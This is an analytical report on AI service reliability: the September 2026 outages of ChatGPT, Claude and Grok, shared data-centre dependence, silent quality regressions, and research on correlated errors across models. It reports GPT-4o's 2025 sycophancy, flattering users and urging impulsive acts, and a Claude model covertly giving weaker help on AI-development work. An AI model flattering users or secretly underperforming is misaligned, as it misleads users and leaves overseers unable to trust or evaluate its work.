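Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages on 3 September, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Early speculation had focused on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all use it and users were reporting trouble with it. That theory still appears in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, which also misdates the event to June 2024.

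### Claude's computers in Memphis

Claude depends partly on data centres owned by the maker of Grok, whether or not that played a part in the outages on 3 September. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced on 6 May that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The deal covers all of the site's computing capacity, which is more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its newer data centres because of slow connections and mismatched chips.

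SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments at first. It described capacity at both the first site and a second, Colossus II. The arrangement has grown since the outage. In October Anthropic told investors that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. It expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December, after which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

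A company choosing Grok as a fallback for Claude could easily miss that a flood or power failure in Memphis might affect both, because the two have different developers, models and APIs. The dependence is also commercial, since either side can end the agreements described in SpaceX's prospectus with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk has also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

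Losing the Memphis data center would probably not stop Claude altogether, because Anthropic also runs it on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon alone agreed to add nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, about three times the capacity of Colossus 1. More likely, Claude would run short of capacity and reject some requests, which fits what users saw on 3 September.

That doesn't prove that Memphis was the cause. Grok now uses Colossus 2 and 3, more than ten miles from Colossus 1, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. A fault confined to Colossus 1 should not have affected Grok. A single fault could have hit both Claude and Grok only if it was in something they shared, such as Colossus 2, a power supply or a network.

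The timing is the best evidence for a link between those two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude has 100 outages a year, at random times. The chance that one starts within ten minutes of a given Grok outage, before or after, is:

100 outages × 20 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 0.4%

That is about one in 260. The actual chance of a coincidence is somewhat higher, because outages probably cluster in American working hours, when engineers make changes and demand is high. A shared fault in Memphis is still the most likely explanation for Claude's errors, given the apology to partners, but this is an inference.

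ChatGPT's outage is easier to put down to chance. It only had to start during the 215 minutes that Grok was down, and the same calculation gives odds of about 4%. OpenAI's account is also fairly credible, because the company has blamed suppliers when they were at fault. In November 2025 it traced a failure of its websites to an outside network company (OpenAI, 2025), and in July 2026 it traced a longer outage to an infrastructure provider's failed maintenance (OpenAI, 2026). It has also made routing mistakes before. *Increased errors in the API* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a faulty rule that sent requests to the wrong servers for 13 minutes.

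Anthropic said in *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* that an unnamed supplier's error had triggered an outage in October 2025. It did not mention a supplier in its September 2026 statement, but this is only weak evidence against the Memphis explanation because the statement was so short.

### Outage reports are not a count of users

Most of the figures for the size of ChatGPT's outage came from Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. Dhaka Tribune's *ChatGPT hit by widespread outage as reports surge past 43,000* (2026) gives more than 5,000 reports shortly before 15:00 UTC, over 22,000 within minutes, and then more than 43,000. Downdetector later gave a total of more than 340,000, its highest for a ChatGPT outage in over a year.

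The smaller numbers each come from one moment, so they depend on when a journalist checked. The total covers the whole disruption, but it counts reports rather than affected users. Some people may report the problem twice, and most never visit the site. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly 3,500 for every report.

The number of reports also depends on who uses the tracker. Pulsetic, a smaller service, recorded a peak of 185 reports an hour for Claude and 11 for ChatGPT. Those figures would make Claude's outage about 17 times as large as ChatGPT's, which is very unlikely given how many more people use ChatGPT. Downdetector is better for showing when a problem started, or whether it was bigger than the same service's previous outages, than for comparing different services.

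Users can also report the wrong service. Someone whose Cursor session fails may blame Claude, and someone who reads that every chatbot is down may blame Gemini for a slow home connection. Such mistakes may explain some of the Gemini complaints.

Other sources give little information about how many people were affected. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, another AI-generated entry, refers to "thousands of users", which is almost certainly far too low. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice from its computing department, confirmed problems with OpenAI's services and later added Claude. The University of Iowa warned its users about the outages but had seen no direct effect on campus.

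### Person-hours lost by ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has not said how many people its routing error affected, so an estimate has to start from the weekly total:

people affected = weekly users × share who use ChatGPT that day × visits each × share of visits in the 34 minutes × share that fail

In half an hour, few people make two separate visits, so counting visits is close enough to counting people.

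| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users in September | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Share who use it on a given Thursday | 40% | 60% |
| Separate visits per person that day | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the day's visits in the 34 minutes | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Share of those visits that fail | 25% | 100% |
| People affected | 2.4 million | 76 million |
| Average time without the service | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
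| Person-hours lost | 0.7 million | 21 million |

Only the number of weekly users and the 34-minute duration are based on published figures. The shares and the number of visits are guesses. Thirty-four minutes is 2.4% of a day, and the high case is based on the assumption that those minutes were 50% busier than average, since it was morning in New York, afternoon in London and evening in Delhi. The share of visits that failed is especially uncertain because OpenAI said only that "some users" lost access. The average wait is 17 minutes, half the outage, assuming that people arrived at a steady rate.

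The low case is probably too low, because it implies that Downdetector received one report for every seven people affected, implausibly many for a website that most people never visit. The high case implies one report for about every 220. The true loss was therefore probably at least a few million person-hours.

The later errors would not change this estimate much. They would add just under 2 million person-hours if we use the high case's figures for users and visits and assume that one visit in ten failed between 15:17 and 16:55, with five minutes lost to each failure.

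The person-hours in the table measure time without ChatGPT, not lost work. If the people affected lost an average of five minutes of work each, they lost less than a third of those hours. Claude and Grok were down for longer, but a similar estimate for Claude would need its error rate, which Anthropic did not give in its status posts.

### When switching provider works

The usual advice for an outage is to switch to another provider. The table shows how well that would have worked on 3 September. It uses the outage times the companies reported and treats each service as unusable until it recovered, which overstates Claude's outage because Claude still answered some requests.

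| Main service | Minutes down | Fallback | Minutes the fallback was working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 173 | ChatGPT | 139 |
| Claude | 173 | Grok | 7 |
| Grok | 215 | ChatGPT | 181 |
| Grok | 215 | Claude | 49 |
| ChatGPT | 34 | Claude | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 34 | Grok | 0 |

ChatGPT was a good fallback for Claude and Grok users, at least if its later errors were mild. If those errors made it unusable, it covered only 80 minutes of Claude's 173-minute outage. Neither Claude nor Grok was a reliable substitute for ChatGPT users, although both had been working normally an hour and a half earlier.

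Perplexity, an AI search service, had no reported problems, according to Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*. Anthropic did not list Sonnet 5, a less capable Claude model, among the affected models, though WIRED reports that it seemed to have brief trouble shortly after 16:00. A company that could accept weaker answers might have kept working for most of the morning by using Sonnet 5, without changing providers.

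A company's software will switch to a backup model automatically only if someone has programmed it to. Ticong recommends testing this in advance by temporarily removing the main model. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. Google's problem with newly created API keys shows why preparation matters. A company signing up for Gemini for the first time during the outage would have needed one of these keys, while a company with an older key might not have noticed the problem.

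Even a well-prepared switch to another provider fails if the same fault stops both. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a fault they share. Each is still down 1% of the time, but the shared fault alone stops both for 0.1% of the time. With the occasional overlap of their separate faults, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year, almost eleven times as long as if their failures were independent.

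Customers can't do this calculation for real providers without knowing what those providers share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when overlapping failures go unexplained, businesses can't judge how dependent they are or how likely a repeat is.

A surge of users leaving one service can also overload the next. This is a possible but unlikely explanation for ChatGPT's outage on 3 September, though ITPro reports that some people on X thought Claude and Grok users had overwhelmed the service. ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok, whereas people looking for a substitute would have started arriving within minutes. "Page not found" errors also fit a routing mistake better than a shortage of capacity.

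ChatGPT is also so large that users switching from Claude would add little to its traffic. If people use each service about equally often, a tenth of Claude's estimated 245 million monthly users would increase ChatGPT's traffic by only about 2%, while a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users would increase Claude's by about half. The danger is greatest when the largest service fails and its users all try a smaller one.

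Users leaving ChatGPT may have overloaded another service in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity went down on the same morning. Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). The company did not say where the requests came from, but ChatGPT's users are a likely source. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes a slower case, in which Claude failed after a campaign had urged people for days to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

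A business can avoid both the shared fault and the surge by keeping a small open-weight model on its own computers, one of the suggestions International Business Times collected after the outages. Other companies' customers could not use up that model's capacity, but it would do worse on difficult work, and the business would have to maintain the computers.

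## Changes in model behaviour that reached users unannounced: GPT-4o and Claude, 2025

When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down in September 2026, their users got error messages and knew something was wrong. A model can also keep answering every request but give worse answers than it did the day before. A chatbot's answers vary from one request to the next even when it is working properly, so users can easily mistake a decline for bad luck.

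Two cases from 2025 are unusually clear because the companies published detailed accounts. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In August and September, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Both companies test their changes before release, but the tests missed these problems.

### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

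OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and by the following May it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. OpenAI first trains a base model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well.

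Each score combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a user describes a rash plan, and the model can either point out the risks or praise the plan. The frank answer might score 8 on the main signal and 5 on a signal based on users' approval, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

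| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the main reward signal has 80% of the weight and the second has 20%, training favours the frank answer, but changing the split to 60/40 makes it favour the flattering one, even though the signals themselves are the same. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but the company thinks something similar happened in April 2025. That month's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting excessive agreement.

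OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without individual changes to see which ones mattered. The explanation is plausible but untested. It is consistent with *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, in which OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who had found the shorter account "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good outage report, though the fault was in the model's personality.

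Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual name for this behaviour, sycophancy, makes it sound less serious than it was.

### Why testing missed it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. The update did well on evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. But none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious use rather than ordinary use, such as asking for advice about a marriage.

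OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who got it seemed to like it. The test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the fault probably improved the results. The test had the same weakness as the training, much as CrowdStrike's automatic checker relied on the same wrong number that had caused its crash. CrowdStrike now releases updates to a small group first, but this does little to catch a fault that users like.

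Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of their human raters instead of improving their answers. By that definition, user ratings are among the worst ways to detect sycophancy.

The best warning about the GPT-4o update came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results, released the update and later called that the wrong decision, which is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how many good updates it would block by stopping every release that feels slightly off.

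OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

### Five days and up to 500 million people

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. Changing the prompt works quickly because it needs no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

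The GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, and OpenAI began correcting it after about three. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who noticed that ChatGPT had started praising everything had no announcement to explain the change.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account. This is the best figure for the number exposed, but it is a little high because it includes people who visited that week only before the update arrived or after it was withdrawn. The number affected must be lower still, because a sycophantic answer might well follow a question about whether to confront a boss, but not a request to convert ounces to grams. If the fault affected 2% of weekly users, it reached 10 million people, and if it affected 20%, it reached 100 million. OpenAI published nothing that shows which figure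 is closer.

Nobody measured the harm. OpenAI listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, and admitted that it had not treated deeply personal advice as a primary focus. Georgetown Law wrote its brief in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such stories are good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but they can't establish how much occurred during the five days in April, or whether the earlier version would have answered the same people differently.

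A proper measurement of the update's effects would compare people who had it with similar people who did not. The A/B test briefly created two such groups, but OpenAI used it to compare ratings and usage. Checking how people were doing some weeks later would have raised privacy problems.

As with SolarWinds, the count of person-hours without the service is zero.

### Three faults in Claude

The GPT-4o fault was in the model, but Claude's faults in August and September 2025 were in the serving system, so how badly they affected a user depended on which computer handled the request. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what went wrong.

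| Fault | Cause | Claude models | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | a wrong setting on TPU servers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | not published |
| Faulty word choice | new code exposed a hidden bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | not published |

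The misrouting began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests went by mistake to servers Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

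Misrouting affected a much smaller share of requests from customers who used the same model through cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

Corrupted text was the easiest fault to recognise. From 25 August, some TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

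Anthropic had already noticed a case of the faulty word choice in December 2024 and written a workaround. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking at random among the likely ones. Claude is too big for one chip, so several chips work out together which tokens are the most likely. Some steps in this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether.

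In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. Claude used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and with some combinations of settings this method returned completely wrong results. CrowdStrike's flaw had similarly stayed hidden for months because its earlier rules never used the faulty part.

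This bug was frustrating to investigate because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

### Why a fault in 0.8% of requests is hard to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change, because the change looked routine.

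Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Some arithmetic shows how bad the noise can be. If a model gets a share *p* of questions right, its score on a test of *n* questions varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when its requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its average score falls to 79.84%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.3 percentage points, roughly eight times the drop. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If the misrouting rate were 20 times as high, at 16%, the test would need only 625 questions, 1/400 as many.

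Reusing the same questions each time reduces the noise but can't remove it all, because Claude's answers to them vary. Tests on a server that routed every request correctly would not have revealed the misrouting, however many questions they included. Anthropic now plans to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Detection was also harder because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can end well despite a bad step in the middle. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those nobody had reported. Those rules protect users, and weakening them to find bugs faster would do most people more harm than good.

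The complaints also seemed to contradict each other, partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing wrong.

A fault with a known symptom is far easier to catch. English answers should almost never contain stray Thai characters, so a single example is strong evidence of a fault. If one answer in 1,000 had them, a program that checked 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. After the incidents, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. Both will help if the same faults recur, but they could miss a fault with a new symptom.

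The first public description also understated the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, reported on 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began, that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The notice was accurate about most of August, but it did not mention the hour in which 16% of requests were misrouted, or the 30% of Claude Code users who had at least one message misrouted. It also listed the bug as resolved, but according to the full account, the repair was not finished until 16 September on Anthropic's own service and 18 September on Bedrock.

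### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode seven months later, in which three changes made Claude Code worse while the API worked normally.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Long thinking had made the program look frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and complaints grew until Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

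The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also made users run through their paid allowances faster. The company did not catch the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test or use by its own staff, and it needed more than a week to find the cause. In a later experiment, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

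On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a wider set of evaluations, removing instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limit in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Running evaluations on live servers, one of the remedies from 2025, might not have caught any of these faults, because they were in the application.

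Anthropic has not published the share of users affected. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Users angry enough to cancel are not a representative sample, but they may have noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. On 23 April Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, which gave some compensation without anyone having to work out how much each subscriber had lost.

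### How long the faults lasted

OpenAI posted its first notice of the September 2026 outage a quarter of an hour after it began. When a model's answers get worse instead, someone has to notice the problem before they can convince others that it is real.

| Fault | Began | First correction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days |
| Claude, misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
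| Claude, corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude, faulty word choice | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 days |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The dates come from the companies' own accounts. People noticed the sycophancy quickly because it reached so many of them at once and was noticeable to anyone who got a gushing answer. The length limit was removed quickly because engineers were already looking for problems. The lower effort lasted 34 days because Anthropic, although it knew exactly what it had changed, was slow to decide that the change was a mistake. Anthropic fixed the faulty word choice in Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but not in Opus 3 until 12 September.

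Visible faults can end within hours. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model intermittently gave incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours that August. Such answers are almost as easy to notice as error messages, but a fluent answer with a mistake in it looks like any other.

The delay also removes the benefit of having a second provider ready, because a customer who would switch during an outage has no reason to switch while the first provider keeps answering.

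### Changes that users cannot check

Some users suspected that Anthropic was quietly making Claude worse to save money. In 2025 the company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs makes this believable, but customers have no practical way to verify it. In April 2026 it went further and wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is generous, because in the month it described, the company had knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in return for speed.

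The claim fits even less well with an early feature of Claude Fable 5. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model was designed to give weaker help with developing other advanced AI systems, such as designing chips or training new language models. Fable 5's other safeguards openly passed blocked requests to an older model, but this one gave the user no sign. Anthropic had disclosed the feature in the technical document it published with the model, but a user who got a poor answer would not have known that it was deliberate. Critics objected that nobody could fairly measure the model's performance under these conditions. Anthropic conceded that it had underestimated the need for transparency, and then made the safeguard visible.

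In August 2026, a ChatGPT customer who had asked for GPT-5.6 with extended thinking appeared to get an answer from a smaller model instead. The technical data that OpenAI's servers sent back listed GPT-5.5-mini as the model that answered. No notice appeared, according to the customer's posts in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. Very few customers would think to check this data, and one person's records can't establish how many others had the same problem or whether it was a bug.

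### A small error rate at a billion users

Each of these faults began at a particular time, so engineers could in principle compare the answers from before and after. But a model also makes mistakes when it is working as intended, and those have no start date or incident report.

A billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026). For illustration, if each person got ten answers a week and 1% of answers contained a real mistake, ChatGPT would give 100 million answers with real mistakes a week.

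If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 1.1%, it would add 10 million wrong answers a week, but each user would get one extra wrong answer only about every 100 weeks. No individual could notice this, and on a test of 1,000 questions the model would make one more mistake.

A calculation like this depends on the error rate it uses, and a rate measured on one kind of question doesn't apply to the rest. If a model gets 10% of difficult medical questions wrong, it would be wrong to apply that rate to every request, since many people only want help with an email. The rate also varies between groups of users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update for paying customers that was meant to make answers more factually reliable. Free users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats. An average across ChatGPT would hide any difference in error rate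 between the two models.

Not every wrong answer misleads someone, because the reader may spot the mistake, check the answer elsewhere or never act on it. Estimating how many do mislead requires two more proportions, and both are guesses here.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a week | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share that the reader relies on | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those in which the reader misses the mistake | 20% | 80% |
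| Answers that mislead someone | 2 million | 40 million |

The two cases differ by a factor of 20, although the error rate is the same in both. The higher share of missed mistakes is probably more accurate for the questions that matter most, because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know and can't easily tell when it is wrong.

Even the bottom row does not count people harmed. One person may receive several misleading answers in a week, and many people will suffer only trivial harm. But a teacher who puts a wrong answer into a lesson misleads a whole class, and a company's software can pass the same mistake to thousands of customers. Asking a second model is an easy way to check an answer, provided that the second model does not make the same mistake.

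## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

A business can check a model's answers automatically by sending each request to several models and accepting the majority answer. How much this limits the reach of an error depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong.

### Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, B also fails on 10% of the questions that A gets wrong, so both fail on 10 questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both fail on 100. Testing each model alone would show a 10% error rate in either case.

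Correlated errors are errors that different models make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If both models have an error rate of *p*, then:

correlation = (share of questions both get wrong − *p*²) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*))

| Correlation | Questions both get wrong | A's 100 mistakes that B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

When models A and B are both wrong, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer. Anyone who compares two different answers can see that at least one is wrong, but if the answers match, B's seems to confirm A's.

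### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests, and a résumé-screening task of their own. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. This excludes the many cases in which accurate models agree because both are right.

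| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes a chance match less likely.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question about Australia's capital offers Sydney, Perth and Hobart as wrong options, most people who get it wrong will independently choose Sydney. The 60% figure therefore doesn't prove that the models have a common origin. The reason for the agreement hardly matters for how far an error reaches, though, because a user who gets "Sydney" from two models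 is misinformed either way.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) applied a stricter test to 38 models, using ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted.

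Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes two models agree on their mistakes. The figures below, derived from their estimates, show how many percentage points each factor adds to the agreement rate.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

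On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as coming from the same company for how similar two models' errors were. In the résumé task, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers measured the models' errors against people's ratings of a quarter of the pairs. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* describes a different measure of shared mistakes, which showed the same trend across more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*.

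Two models from different companies can make almost identical errors. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost no errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

### Whether another company's model helps

Newer models from competing companies still share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with an agreed right choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

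If two models are each wrong on 8% of questions, both would be wrong on 0.64% if their errors were independent, and on about 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. The second model would then be right on only about 38% of the questions the first got wrong, instead of 92%. It would still help, but far less than a buyer of two separate products might expect.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether leading models make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for every model. They adjusted for how difficult each question was for a group of smaller models, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed. Leading models from different companies were also about as correlated (0.42) as Google's Gemini models were with one another (0.40).

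The overlap varies by model pair and by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 for a cluster of other models. Claude and Gemini were the two best models in that comparison, so better models don't always become more alike.

A weaker model can be a more independent check, but it is also less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' test, errors by the leading models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of just 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures gives the following trade-off for someone checking a model that is wrong 8% of the time.

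| Model used as a check | Mistakes it would dispute | Questions on which it would dispute a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | about 38% | about 3% |
| A small open-weight model | about 55% | about 30% |

The small model would catch more mistakes, but the user would have to look into a false alarm on nearly every third question.

Tieman and Markou suggest a way to find models that differ without giving up accuracy. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with ordinary file-compression software. Texts with similar patterns compress well together, so a smaller combined file indicates more similar models. The least similar pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship is fairly weak but appeared on all ten sets of questions. Customers can run this test without access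 to the models' internals.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each pair shares 10 mistakes, as expected if the models were independent. The correlation between any two models is then zero. All three may still fail on the same 10 questions, or each pair may share a different 10, so that all three never miss the same question.

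Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put this share at only 2.3%. A system that votes among models, or picks one model for each question, cannot get such questions right because none of its models does.

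Some of the 17 may be grading errors, which would look the same as mistakes made by every model. Chen acknowledges that the automatic grading can misread answers, and the best single model scored only 83.6% on these questions, which is surprisingly low for a leading model in 2026.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the format of the questions. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when given answer options, but every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%) when the options were removed. A model that knows nothing can still guess the right option, and in a large group at least one usually does. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so multiple-choice leaderboards probably understate how often every model fails. But five AI models graded the open answers, and they may have made systematic errors of their own.

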